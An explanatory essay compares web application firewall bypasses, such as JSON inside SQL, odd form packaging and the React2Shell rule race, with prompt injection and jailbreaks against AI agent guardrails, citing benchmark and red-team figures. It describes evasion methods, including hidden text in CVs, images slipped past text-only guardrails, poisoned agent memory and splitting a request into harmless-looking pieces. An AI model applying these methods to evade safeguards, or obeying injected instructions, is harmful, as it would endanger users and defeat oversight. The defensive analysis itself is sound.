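Web application firewalls have repeatedly let through attacks that they already had rules against. The rules were often good enough, but the firewall interpreted the request differently from the application behind it, so it never checked the rule against the text the application processed. Emergency rules for newly discovered flaws have also needed repeated repairs, though they gave website owners extra time to update their software. Agent guardrails can fail in the same way when the guardrail and the agent receive different text.

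### How a firewall decides

Before a WAF can check a request, it has to parse it, or split it into parts such as the web address, cookies and form fields. In *WAFFLED* (2025), Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues explain that a typical rule names a part of the request, a comparison, a value and an action. A rule for the lunch notes might block any note whose message field contains "lunch is at noon". If no rule matches, the firewall forwards the request.

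Many WAFs use the Core Rule Set, a free collection of rules from OWASP, or base their own rules on it. *ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) reports that version 4.0.0 has 319 rules, 60 of them for SQL injection. Each rule that a request matches adds points to the request's score. The OWASP Core Rule Set's *Paranoia Levels* recommends a blocking threshold of 5, which a single match with a critical rule reaches. Raising the threshold to 10 would reduce false alarms, but the firewall could then never block a type of attack that only one rule detects.

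Operators can instead make the firewall stricter or more lenient by changing the paranoia level, which determines how many rules are active. Each level includes all the rules of the levels below it. Cloudflare offers its customers the same four levels.

| Paranoia level | Intended use | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | Any website | Hardly any |
| 2 | Sites with real user data, such as an ordinary online shop | Some |
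| 3 | Online banking | Many |
| 4 | An organisation's most valuable systems | Very many |

Strict rules raise false alarms because SQL shares words such as "select", "from" and "where", and punctuation such as the apostrophe, with ordinary writing. *A Classification of SQL Injection Attacks and Countermeasures* (Halfond, Viegas and Orso, 2006) points out that a filter that blocks these will also block the name O'Brian.

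Operators deal with false alarms by writing exclusions, which turn a rule off for part of a site. At level 4 this can take many weeks. The OWASP Core Rule Set guide warns that a badly tuned firewall may annoy users so much that the owner turns the whole rule set off. The guide recommends running the stricter rules without blocking at first, writing exclusions for the false alarms they raise, and only then turning blocking on.

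Scano and colleagues measured the trade-off on 5,000 SQL injection attacks and 5,000 harmless requests. At a false alarm rate of 1%, level 1 caught 92.5% of the attacks, level 2 caught 75.45%, and levels 3 and 4 each caught 68.55%. The stricter levels did worse because their extra rules also matched harmless requests. Keeping false alarms at 1% required a higher threshold, which let more attacks through.

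The comparison puts the stricter levels at a disadvantage, since a careful operator would have written exclusions first. The extra rules contained useful information. When a training program set the points for each rule, detection at levels 2 to 4 rose to about 99% at the same false alarm rate, while level 1 stayed at 92.5%. But these attacks came from a fixed collection, and nobody adapted them to the new scores.

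### Encodings that another program undoes

Halfond and colleagues sorted SQL injection into seven types. Six of them do something to the database, such as extracting data or getting past a login. The seventh, alternate encodings, only helps the others avoid detection.

Attackers can disguise an attack by encoding its characters differently. This works because a request passes through several programs on its way to the database, and each can have its own way of writing special characters. A sequence that has no meaning in the web application may represent an ordinary letter in the database. Halfond and colleagues report that attackers had been "very successful" with this method. Akhavani and colleagues report that by 2025, WAF makers had taken measures against most of the well-known disguises.

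### Ten years of unread syntax

A database can also gain new features while the firewall stays the same. *{JS-ON: Security-OFF}*, by the security company Claroty, describes how this led to a general way past WAFs in 2022. Claroty had found an SQL injection flaw in software for managing wireless networks. The software joined user input directly to a database command instead of using a prepared statement, which fixes the command's structure in advance. The attack worked on the researchers' own copy of the software, but an Amazon WAF blocked it in the cloud version.

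The researchers set up their own website behind the same firewall and sent it hundreds of requests to learn how it made decisions. They concluded that WAFs generally detect SQL injection by counting words typical of SQL or by trying to parse parts of the request as SQL. Most do both, but both methods require the firewall to recognise SQL.

Databases began supporting JSON, a common format for exchanging data, as early as 2012, and by 2022 all the major ones accepted JSON expressions inside SQL commands by default. WAF makers had not kept up, so when the researchers added a little JSON to a known attack, the database could parse the whole command but the firewall no longer recognised it as SQL.

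The method worked against products from Palo Alto Networks, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, F5 and Imperva. Check Point's firewall already protected against it. Claroty added the method to a popular open-source attack tool, so using it no longer took special skill. All five companies had updated their products by the time Claroty published the details, according to The Daily Swig.

The OWASP Core Rule Set already had a rule that caught an example of the attack, but only at paranoia level 2 or above, so websites with the default settings were exposed. Its team started testing the day after Claroty's publication on 8 December 2022 and added a rule at the default level on 14 December. F5 fixed the problem with new signatures. ArvinF (2022), an F5 engineer, notes in *Mitigating JSON-based SQL injection with BIG-IP ASM / Advanced WAF Attack Signatures* that F5 reclassified these as "medium accuracy"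 on 29 December.

Six days is a quick response to a published attack, but the gap had existed for about ten years before anyone published it. A new signature for JSON also won't catch attacks that use the next feature databases add. To avoid a repeat, a WAF maker would have to follow every change to the databases its customers use.

### Unchanged attacks in unusual packaging

Akhavani and colleagues left the attack unchanged and altered only the formatting around it. A website can receive the contents of a form in several formats, each with its own way of marking where one field ends and the next begins. In the lunch notes, a line across the page might separate the message above from the doodles below. If the sender draws two lines, the filter may read only to the first while the friend reads to the second. The filter then skips the words between the lines, even though they are the words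 it searches for.

The researchers tested WAFs from Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, as well as ModSecurity, all with default settings. Each firewall protected small websites built with widely used web frameworks, the ready-made software that handles a site's requests. A program then generated 373,670 requests, each containing a simple attack that every firewall normally blocked. The requests used JSON, XML or a format for forms that include files.

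A request counted as a bypass only if it passed the firewall and the website then recovered the attack from it. Most web application firewalls let through requests they can't parse, so without the second requirement more than half of the altered requests could have counted as bypasses, including many that no website could have read.

After removing unnecessary changes and duplicates, the researchers had 1,207 bypasses: 557 in JSON, 351 in the format used for file uploads and 299 in XML. They counted each combination of firewall and framework separately, so there are fewer than 1,207 different tricks. The bypasses fall into 24 classes. The paper's abstract reports bypasses in all five firewalls, but its results list none for Amazon's. Amazon's firewall was among those bypassed using JSON in 2022, so this result suggests that careful parsing can close many of these gaps.

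Many websites accept formats they never use themselves, so an attacker doesn't always need a site that uses one of the three. The researchers took 100 "forgot password" pages from popular sites, excluded about half for reasons such as language, and resubmitted ordinary form requests in the format for files. More than 90% of the sites accepted both versions. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds more widely, an attacker can often choose whichever format the firewall handles worst.

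The proposed defence is a normaliser that sits in front of the firewall. It parses each request strictly according to the published standard and rejects any that violate it or use outdated features. It then rewrites each remaining request in one standard form, keeping only the necessary parts. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich designed a normaliser for network traffic on the same principle in 2001.

Akhavani and colleagues tested the prototype on 63 bypasses from all 12 classes in the file-upload format. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other 8, which Cloudflare's WAF then blocked. It also accepted valid requests from the test collections of three existing programs. The prototype doesn't handle JSON or XML, and the study did not measure how many legitimate requests it would reject on real websites. They acknowledge that WAF makers may tolerate irregular requests because some customers depend on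 those requests.

Alternate encodings, JSON inside SQL and unusual packaging all work because the firewall parses a request differently from the application behind it. Ptacek and Newsham had found the same weakness in network detectors. Writing more rules for known attacks doesn't help much, because the firewall still applies them to its own parse of the request.

### A race over React2Shell

In late 2025 firewall makers had to write rules for a flaw in React that attackers would soon know about. React is widely used software for building websites, and many sites use it through Next.js, a framework that the hosting company Vercel maintains. The React team announced on 3 December that anyone could run their own code on an affected server by sending it a single malicious request, without logging in (React, 2025). The flaw, later nicknamed React2Shell, received the maximum severity score of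 10.

Lachlan Davidson, who discovered the vulnerability, reported it privately, which gave defenders a head start. The React team used the time to prepare a fix and warn hosting companies, which wrote firewall rules before the public announcement.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 November | Davidson reports the flaw |
| 1 December | The React team has a fix and contacts hosting companies |
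| 2 December | Cloudflare turns on a rule that blocks the attack |
| 3 December | React announces the flaw and releases the fix |
| 4 December | Working attack code becomes public |
| 5 December | Vercel announces extra rules for new variants of the attack |
| 10 December | Cloudflare releases an improved rule |

Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* (2025) reports that the company saw no attempts to exploit React2Shell between turning on its first rule and the announcement of the flaw, but that attacks began within hours of the announcement. Davidson's website, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), reports that genuine attack code was circulating about 30 hours after the announcement.

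The first rules did not catch everything. Vercel designed its rules with the React team but still found and fixed ways around them as new variants appeared, according to its *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025). Cloudflare added a separate rule against bypasses, which its *WAF Release* (2025) describes as an improved detection.

Vercel also offered outside researchers $50,000 for each verified way past its firewall and paid $1 million for 20 of them, according to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) says that 116 researchers took part and that the company updated its firewall 20 times in 48 hours. These researchers were skilled and well paid, so ordinary attackers would probably have found fewer holes in the same time. Even so, there were at least 20 ways around rules written by experts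 who knew the flaw in detail.

Vercel's firewall blocked more than 6 million attempts in the following weeks. That figure alone can't show how well the firewall worked, because it leaves out the attacks that the firewall missed. Vercel also had data from a second defence, on the computers that run its customers' websites, and used it to judge the firewall "extraordinarily effective". Vercel has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but a second defence behind the firewall is the right place to look for missed attacks.

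Cloudflare's rules recorded 582 million matches between 3 and 11 December. Many came from tools that scan the internet for vulnerable websites, and some of these tools appear to belong to security companies. The number is therefore a better measure of how quickly the news spread than of how many people were trying to break in.

### The patch and the outage

The React team's fix removed the flaw itself, so it worked however an attacker disguised the request. React, Cloudflare and Vercel all warned website owners not to depend on the hosting companies' temporary protection. Vercel also advised customers whose applications were online and unpatched at 1 p.m. Pacific time on 4 December to replace their passwords and keys, even though its firewall rules had been in place since before the announcement. CyberScoop reports that more than 60 organisations had suffered attacks by mid-December.

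Patching also took more than one round. About a week after the first fix, React (2025) announced further flaws in the same software, including one that could crash a server and another that could expose its source code. Cloudflare lists a later rule for an incomplete fix of the crash flaw. React compared the pattern to Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in the logging software Log4j. But each of these flaws needed its own fix, while a single flaw can require any number of firewall rules.

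The hurry also contributed to an outage on 5 December, when a change connected with the React2Shell rules made websites behind Cloudflare fail for about 25 minutes. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its firewall had been inspecting only the first 128 kilobytes of a request's contents, while Next.js accepts up to 1 megabyte by default. The firewall could therefore miss part of what the website would process, which is another kind of mismatch between a filter and an interpreter.

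Cloudflare began raising its limit to 1 megabyte gradually so that it could stop if something went wrong. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off through a different system, which sent the change to every server within seconds. The change triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and the affected servers returned errors for almost every request.

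The servers in effect failed closed, blocking legitimate users as well as attackers. Cloudflare said it would change critical parts of its network to fall back on a working configuration or let traffic through without scoring it, and that some services would probably let customers choose. For a company that carries so much of the web's traffic, a few uninspected requests may do less damage than an outage, though a bank might decide otherwise.

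### What a firewall is good for

React2Shell shows that the main use of a WAF is to protect websites until they are patched. A hosting company can put one rule in front of all its customers' websites in a few hours, while each website owner has to find, test and install the update. Cloudflare turned on its rule at 5 p.m. GMT on 2 December, and Vercel told customers to assume the worst if they were still unpatched 52 hours after that. A rule that stops the first and most common versions of an attack is valuable in those hours, even if a skilled attacker could get past it.

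In 2026 the Next.js maintainers introduced scheduled security releases, accompanied by measures such as firewall rules to protect applications whose owners haven't yet installed the update.

Some flaws leave no pattern for a rule to match. In May 2026 React and Next.js fixed another batch of flaws, and Vercel added no rules because the flaws could not be "reliably blocked at the WAF layer". Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that rules written for earlier React flaws already covered one in this batch that could crash servers.

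Guillermo Rauch of Vercel wrote that people regard WAFs as a "bandaid" because they can be easy to bypass or unable to interpret the formats that applications use. In response, Vercel made its firewall parse the format in which React sends data to servers. This may be the firewall's most lasting improvement, because every rule now checks requests parsed more as React parses them, at least until the format changes.

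### When a guardrail and an agent read different text

An agent guardrail can have all the same mismatches, and an agent receives input from more places than a typical website does. The table compares some of these mismatches with their WAF counterparts.

| Mismatch | Example with a WAF | Example with an agent | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter understands fewer formats | JSON inside SQL | Images sent to a model that can read them, past a guardrail that reads only text | Use a guardrail that handles the same formats, or refuse the others |
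| The filter reads only part of the input | Cloudflare's limit of 128 kilobytes | A guardrail that reads only the latest message | Inspect everything the model will receive |
| The filter and the interpreter divide the input differently | Unusual packaging of form fields | Text hidden on a web page or in a CV | Rebuild the input and give both the same version |
| Some input takes another route | Text stored in a database and used later in a command | Tool results, or notes saved in the agent's memory | Inspect text whenever it enters the model's input |

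In tests by Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, a monitor caught far more prompt injections on time when it could read the whole conversation instead of only the agent's latest message. The monitor used the same model in both cases.

Rebuilding the input helps too, as Guo and Wei found when they removed the hidden parts of web pages. For the CV with the white text, a recruitment system could turn each page into an image, extract the visible words, and give only those words to both the guardrail and the model. This would remove the hidden instruction without anyone recognising it as an attack. The system would lose some information, such as charts or links, and a visible instruction in small print would survive.

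Attacks through stored text are easy to overlook. Halfond and colleagues describe attacks in which an application safely stores a malicious user name, then later uses it without checking because it comes from the application's own database. An agent can use its saved notes unchecked in the same way. A guardrail that checks only new messages would miss the advance approvals that Cisco Talos found in agents' memory files.

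Developers also have to recheck that the filter reads input the same way as the agent whenever the agent changes. For example, a tool that decodes invisible text lets the agent read something the filter may not, just as adding JSON support did for databases. The JSON gap in WAFs went unnoticed for years, and developers can add a tool to an agent in an afternoon.

A guardrail and an agent may interpret the same text differently, especially when the guardrail is a much smaller model. The WAFFLED normaliser could rely on a published standard for valid requests, but no standard defines how a language model will interpret a sentence. A probe of the agent's activations comes closest to sharing the agent's interpretation, though it can still be wrong.

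The agent's commands to its tools are easier to handle because many tools accept only a fixed format. A strict parser can reject commands that don't fit the format and rebuild the others, so the guardrail checks exactly the command the tool will carry out.

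## How well do agent guardrails hold against attackers who adapt?

An adaptive attacker knows or probes a defence and changes the attack to get past it. Guardrails that stop nearly every attack in a fixed test often fail against such attackers. The leading models of 2026 resist them better than earlier models did, partly because developers now train models against automated attackers, but repeated attempts still improve an attacker's chances. Few organisations publish data on real attacks, which so far seem much simpler than those in laboratory tests.

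### Why fixed tests give high scores

Suppose the maker of the lunch filter tests it on 100 notes that people have used to announce lunch. The filter catches 80, and the maker adjusts it until it catches all 100. That score is little evidence that the filter will catch the next note, because the friends will write it after seeing which earlier notes were caught.

Antivirus tests had the same weakness. Virus Bulletin's 1997 comparison used a fixed collection of polymorphic viruses. Viruses spread by copying themselves, so a user's next infection was usually a copy of something already in circulation, and the collection was a reasonable guide to what users would face. It was a poor guide to new viruses, because a virus writer could buy the same scanners as users and keep changing a virus until none of them flagged it. An attacker can write a new prompt in a minute, so a test on old prompts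 probably predicts even less about a guardrail than those tests did about a scanner.

A tester can make the test harder by freezing a scanner on one date and using only viruses that appear later. The scanner's maker then can't prepare for the exact samples, but the people who wrote them may never have tried to evade that scanner.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September 2026, includes a fixed test of this kind. OpenAI had attacker models write jailbreaks against its earlier models, then tried the same prompts on Astra. As OpenAI expected, the earlier models refused less often, because the prompts were designed to beat them. This design gives any newer model an advantage. OpenAI made the test fairer by taking half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used to produce training data, but those prompts were still written against earlier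 models.

Fixed tests also stop being informative as models improve. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, reports that the model's filters reached the top score in a test of whether they flag harmful requests about hacking. In the same document, Anthropic writes that it does not expect these filters to be perfectly robust.

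### Attackers who can see what failed

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attackers got past most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, although most of those defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. A defence that stops nearly every attack in a fixed test may therefore offer almost no protection against a skilled attacker with time to spare.

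In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li set up 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another, sees the reply and tries something different in the next round. In the first round, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded. Within 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0% did, depending on the model under attack.

Some of this rise would have happened without any adaptation. An attacker who makes 15 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. The benchmark also favours the attacker, because the defending model treats every round as a new conversation and so can't detect repeated attempts.

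Three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. Their attacks also had little in common with those in existing benchmarks, so a guardrail trained on those benchmarks would have had few similar examples to learn from.

A model's average attack success rate was a poor predictor of its rate on individual tasks. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% of the time against GPT-5.4, a difference too small to show which model is more resistant. But in one scenario, they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. The 945 recorded attacks work out at 15 per model in each scenario, so 60% means nine successes. Jain and colleagues put the plausible range at 36% to 80% for Claude, which is still above GPT-5.4's upper limit of 30%. The ranking of the models also changed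 considerably between scenarios, so a company that chooses the model with the best average may get the worst one for its task.

AI4I (2026), an Italian institute for industrial AI, found a similar gap with many more attempts. Prompts that used a fixed disguise, such as an encoding or a split into pieces, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacker models that rewrote their prompts after a refusal. These usually succeeded within one or two rewrites, and further rewrites added little. Ready-made encoding and fragmentation, which caused so much trouble for older filters, therefore rarely work on leading models any more, but an attacker who can respond to a refusal may need only a few rewrites.

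### Prompt injection in the developers' reports

Developers have begun to publish how their models perform when an attacker gets many attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave results by task, number of attempts and safeguard setting. Gray Swan, which develops attack tools for testing AI systems, tested Astra for OpenAI. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

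| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |
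| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collection | 15 | Not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collection | 15 | On | 8.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting. When it operated a computer, the safeguards helped, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in more than half of the scenarios. A single figure for the model's resistance to attack would therefore mean very little.

The attempts were far from independent. If they had been, an attacker with a 17.8% chance of success on each attempt would have reached 78.6% by the eighth, but it took 200. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. This is better for the defender than independent attempts would be, but a user whose task is one of the weak scenarios gets no benefit from the strong ones.

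Astra's improvement was much larger in OpenAI's own test than in Gray Swan's. The share of queries on which the model resisted an instruction hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra in OpenAI's test. Failures therefore became about 18 times rarer, while the attack success rate in Gray Swan's test fell by a factor of about three. The two tests count success differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a gap. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which also supplied the attacks for the internal test. Training probably helped most against attacks from a familiar source, as with the guardrails that did worse on other people's collections.

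Even Gray Swan's figure may be too low for an attacker who targets Astra specifically. The test used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions earlier in the year, and nobody adapted them to the new model. An attacker who could study Astra's replies would have more information for designing attacks.

Indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside material, remain much harder to stop than direct ones, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, roughly 75 times the rate. Models of the same generation also differ widely on indirect attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol matched Astra's 99.99% against direct attacks but scored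 97.13% against indirect ones, failing nearly 14 times as often as Astra.

Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. For its predecessor, Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.41% in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker could adapt and had 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% is probably a share of all attempts, in which case the share of scenarios with at least one success would be higher.

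These models already have successors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November.

### Filters against dangerous requests

In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described a new type of guardrail in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Developers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. A language model uses the list to generate many example requests and answers, including translated and disguised ones, and the developers train two filters on these examples. One filter checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as it is produced and can stop it partway through. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

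Testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of a guardrail, looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the guardrail also refused too many harmless requests. A later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of Anthropic's ordinary traffic than the unprotected model did, and needed 23.7% more computation. In a public trial in February 2025, four participants got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

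In January 2026 Anthropic described a cheaper design, in which a probe of the model's activations screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger filter. It added about 1% to computing costs, and testers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so a service with 1,000,000 harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse about 500 of them. Those 500 could still outnumber the real attacks, but the rate is low enough for the filter to block requests automatically.

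For Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the severity of a jailbreak by how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people can find it. The company found none it considered critical. Its automated attacker, which had up to 400 requests per task and learned when the filters blocked it, did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

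Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. The testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions they got some help by splitting a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these sessions led to a working attack, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker sent 200 questions, half of them harmful and half with both good and bad uses. It got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the others.

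These are good results, although Anthropic chose the testers and 74 hours is short compared with the time the public will have. The ten sessions also show why better detection can't solve the whole problem. The filters blocked requests that stated the objective, but Anthropic's policy allows each separate piece, so even a filter that applied the policy perfectly would have let the pieces through too.

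Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than earlier models, so Anthropic set its filters to block some harmless and borderline requests as a precaution. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's. Some blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. This makes false alarms less annoying for users, so a company can use a stricter filter.

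Even so, on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause is consistent with the good results for Fable 5.1. A more capable model can cause more damage each time the filters miss a request, so a miss rate that is acceptable for one model may be too high for the next.

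### Has attacking become harder?

Attackers generally have to work harder in 2026 than they did in 2025. Fixed disguises rarely succeed against leading models, and hired experts can spend days on a well-protected model without finding a method that works generally. Many people who would have tried an attack that took a minute can't carry out one that takes days of skilled work.

Developers also use several layers of defence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes combining model training, isolated environments, blocking filters and monitoring. If one layer misses 5% of attacks and another misses 5% of those, only 0.25% get past both. But if both layers miss the same attacks, 5% still get through. Layers trained on similar examples are likely to miss some of the same attacks, so a developer gains most from adding a layer that works differently, such as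 one that limits the harm an attack can do after the other layers miss it.

Account bans can limit the number of attempts, which matters because attackers are much more likely to succeed when they can try many times. A provider can also become stricter with a user without banning them. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as possibly high-risk. This approach uses evidence from failed attempts, which the defending models in Jain and colleagues' benchmark could not do.

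However, bans work much better against jailbreaks than against prompt injection. A jailbreaker needs an account, while someone who plants an instruction in an email or on a web page only needs an agent to read it, and may not be a customer of the company that runs the model. The attacker can also send the email to many people instead of repeatedly trying one target. Anthropic gives the example of a malicious email that reaches a thousand inboxes and affects every agent that summarises it.

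If each of those agents failed independently 0.21% of the time, Astra's rate in OpenAI's test, about two of them would follow the instruction. In practice, many of the agents may use the same model, so the same email will often work on many of them or on almost none. An attacker therefore has good reason to test an email before sending it. Attackers usually can't see how a stranger's agent responded, but they can set up the same agent privately and practise on it, much as virus writers could buy antivirus scanners to test their viruses.

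Attackers can automate this practice. Language models carried out the attacks in Jain and colleagues' benchmark and in many of the developers' tests, and criminals can use them too. Defenders have the advantage of starting first. Before release, OpenAI can run GPT-Red for as long as it likes and train the model on the attacks that succeed. After release, attackers can study the finished model, and any attack that works remains useful until the developer notices it and responds.

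### Attacks in the wild

TechRepublic points out that the percentages in these tests don't estimate how often real systems are breached. The tests start with the attack already in front of the model. A real breach requires someone to attack, the attack to reach an agent and get past its defences, and the agent to have access to something worth stealing or damaging.

The available field data suggest that most real attempts are simple. In the CV study by Zhang and colleagues, most of the applicants who hid text hid only keywords, and the criminals in Cisco Talos' records relied on a few simple methods. Neither group resembles an attacker model that rewrites its prompt after every refusal. But both studies probably missed some of the more careful attackers.

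Successful attacks are harder to count. In June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. SecurityWeek also reports that a wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

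This is reassuring, but Anthropic has an interest in the answer. Its review could also find only what its reviewers or monitoring tools recognised as dangerous. If a filter passed a request because each piece looked innocent, a later search for dangerous content might miss it for the same reason. Vercel reduced this problem by checking its firewall against data from a second defence.

The evidence that real products have had serious holes is firmer. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an indirect injection could extract data without the user doing anything. The existence of such a flaw doesn't show how many attackers tried to exploit it.

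Real attackers may use simple methods because these still work on many of the systems they attack. If so, laboratory attacks are a better guide to what they will do once simple methods fail. AI4I's results suggest that fixed disguises have almost stopped working on the leading models, and a criminal who wants to switch to adaptive attacks can have a language model rewrite each attempt.

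## What worked against SQL injection, and can agents use it?

Developers have had a reliable way to prevent SQL injection for more than twenty years. A prepared statement sets the structure of a database command before any user's data arrives, so the data can't add instructions. A language model has no such mechanism, because it reads instructions and data as one stream of text. Some newer agent designs provide part of this protection by choosing the agent's actions before outside text can influence the choice. These designs stop almost all prompt injections in tests, but the agents usually complete fewer tasks and can still act on false information.

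### How a login form runs an attacker's command

Halfond, Orso and Manolios (2006), in *Using Positive Tainting and Syntax-Aware Evaluation to Counter SQL Injection Attacks*, use a simple login page as their example. The page asks for a name and a PIN. The web application joins whatever the visitor types to text that its developer wrote, which produces a command like this one, translated into English:

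> Find the account whose name is "doe" and whose PIN is 123.

If the database finds such an account, the application displays it. The quotation marks show where the name starts and ends. An attacker can type a name followed by a quotation mark and the symbol that turns the rest of the line into a comment. The database then ends the name at that quotation mark and skips the PIN check, so the attacker gets into the account without the PIN.

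The developer expected the visitor to supply only a name, but the database receives a single piece of text with no record of who wrote which part. Suppose a canteen manager writes "Serve lunch to" on a slip of paper and Sam adds "Sam and give him the cash box". A worker who sees only the finished slip might hand over the cash box.

Many developers have tried to solve this by cleaning the input. Escaping adds a character before each quotation mark so that the database treats the mark as part of the name. Sanitising removes or rewrites parts of the input that look dangerous. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI advise against relying on such methods. Their *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) describes sanitising techniques as "brittle, difficult to enforce at scale", and often possible to bypass. Developers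 have to clean every input in a way that matches how the database will read it. In the login example, the PIN is a number without quotation marks around it, so escaping quotation marks does not protect that field.

### Fixing the command first

A prepared statement removes the need to clean the input. It works in four steps:

1. The developer writes the command with placeholders: "Find the account whose name is [1] and whose PIN is [2]."
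2. The database parses this command and fixes its structure. No user has typed anything yet.
3. The application sends the visitor's name and PIN separately.
4. The database compares them with the names and PINs it has stored. It never parses them as part of a command.

If the attacker tries the same trick, the database searches for an account with the attacker's entire text as its name, finds none, and the login fails. In the canteen, the manager would print a form with a box marked "name", and the worker would look for a diner called "Sam and give him the cash box", find none and serve nobody.

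If *s*(*u*) is the structure of the command that runs when a user types *u*, a prepared statement guarantees for any two inputs *u* and *u′* that:

*s*(*u*) = *s*(*u′*)

This holds for inputs nobody has thought of yet, so the defender doesn't need to recognise attacks. Encoding or rewording the input makes no difference, because there is no pattern to avoid. There are also no false alarms. A customer called O'Brian can log in normally, even though the apostrophe might trigger a firewall rule.

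The guarantee covers only the structure of the command. A thief with a stolen PIN can still log in, because the database cannot identify who typed it. The guarantee also covers only the commands developers have written this way, and a large application can contain hundreds of commands.

### Marking the text that developers wrote

Rewriting all the commands in an old application takes a lot of work, so Halfond, Orso and Manolios built WASP, a tool that automatically adds similar protection to existing software. It uses positive tainting, which means marking trusted text and tracking it as the program runs. In most web applications, the trusted text is whatever the developers typed into the code.

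WASP marks each character separately, because programs constantly split and join text. Just before a command goes to the database, WASP divides it into keywords, operators and values. Values can come from anyone, but every character in a keyword or operator must be trusted. An ordinary name such as "doe" is untrusted but serves only as a value, so WASP allows it. The attacker's quotation mark and comment symbol act as part of the command, but the developer didn't write them, so WASP blocks the command.

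The team tested WASP on seven web applications, five commercial products and two written by students. A student who had worked on security-testing tools, but wasn't familiar with WASP's method, turned 30 known attacks into 41,449 test inputs. The applications' own checks stopped many of these, but 12,616 succeeded when WASP was off, and WASP stopped all 12,616 when it was on. It also allowed all 5,602 legitimate requests, some of which contained SQL keywords and apostrophes to provoke false alarms. On average, it added about 5 milliseconds to each request.

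The test of WASP left out attacks that work in stages, such as storing text in the database for a later command to use. All the attacks were variations on the same 30 originals. That would be a serious weakness in a test of signatures, but it matters less here because WASP doesn't compare inputs with known attacks.

Earlier tools marked untrusted text instead. Their developers at first marked only what users typed into forms, but attackers could also put text in cookies, uploaded files and the database itself. When a tool's list of untrusted sources is incomplete, an attack can get through without anyone noticing. WASP lists trusted sources, so a missing entry makes it block a legitimate command. Someone will probably notice this during testing and add the source, and the application stays protected in the meantime.

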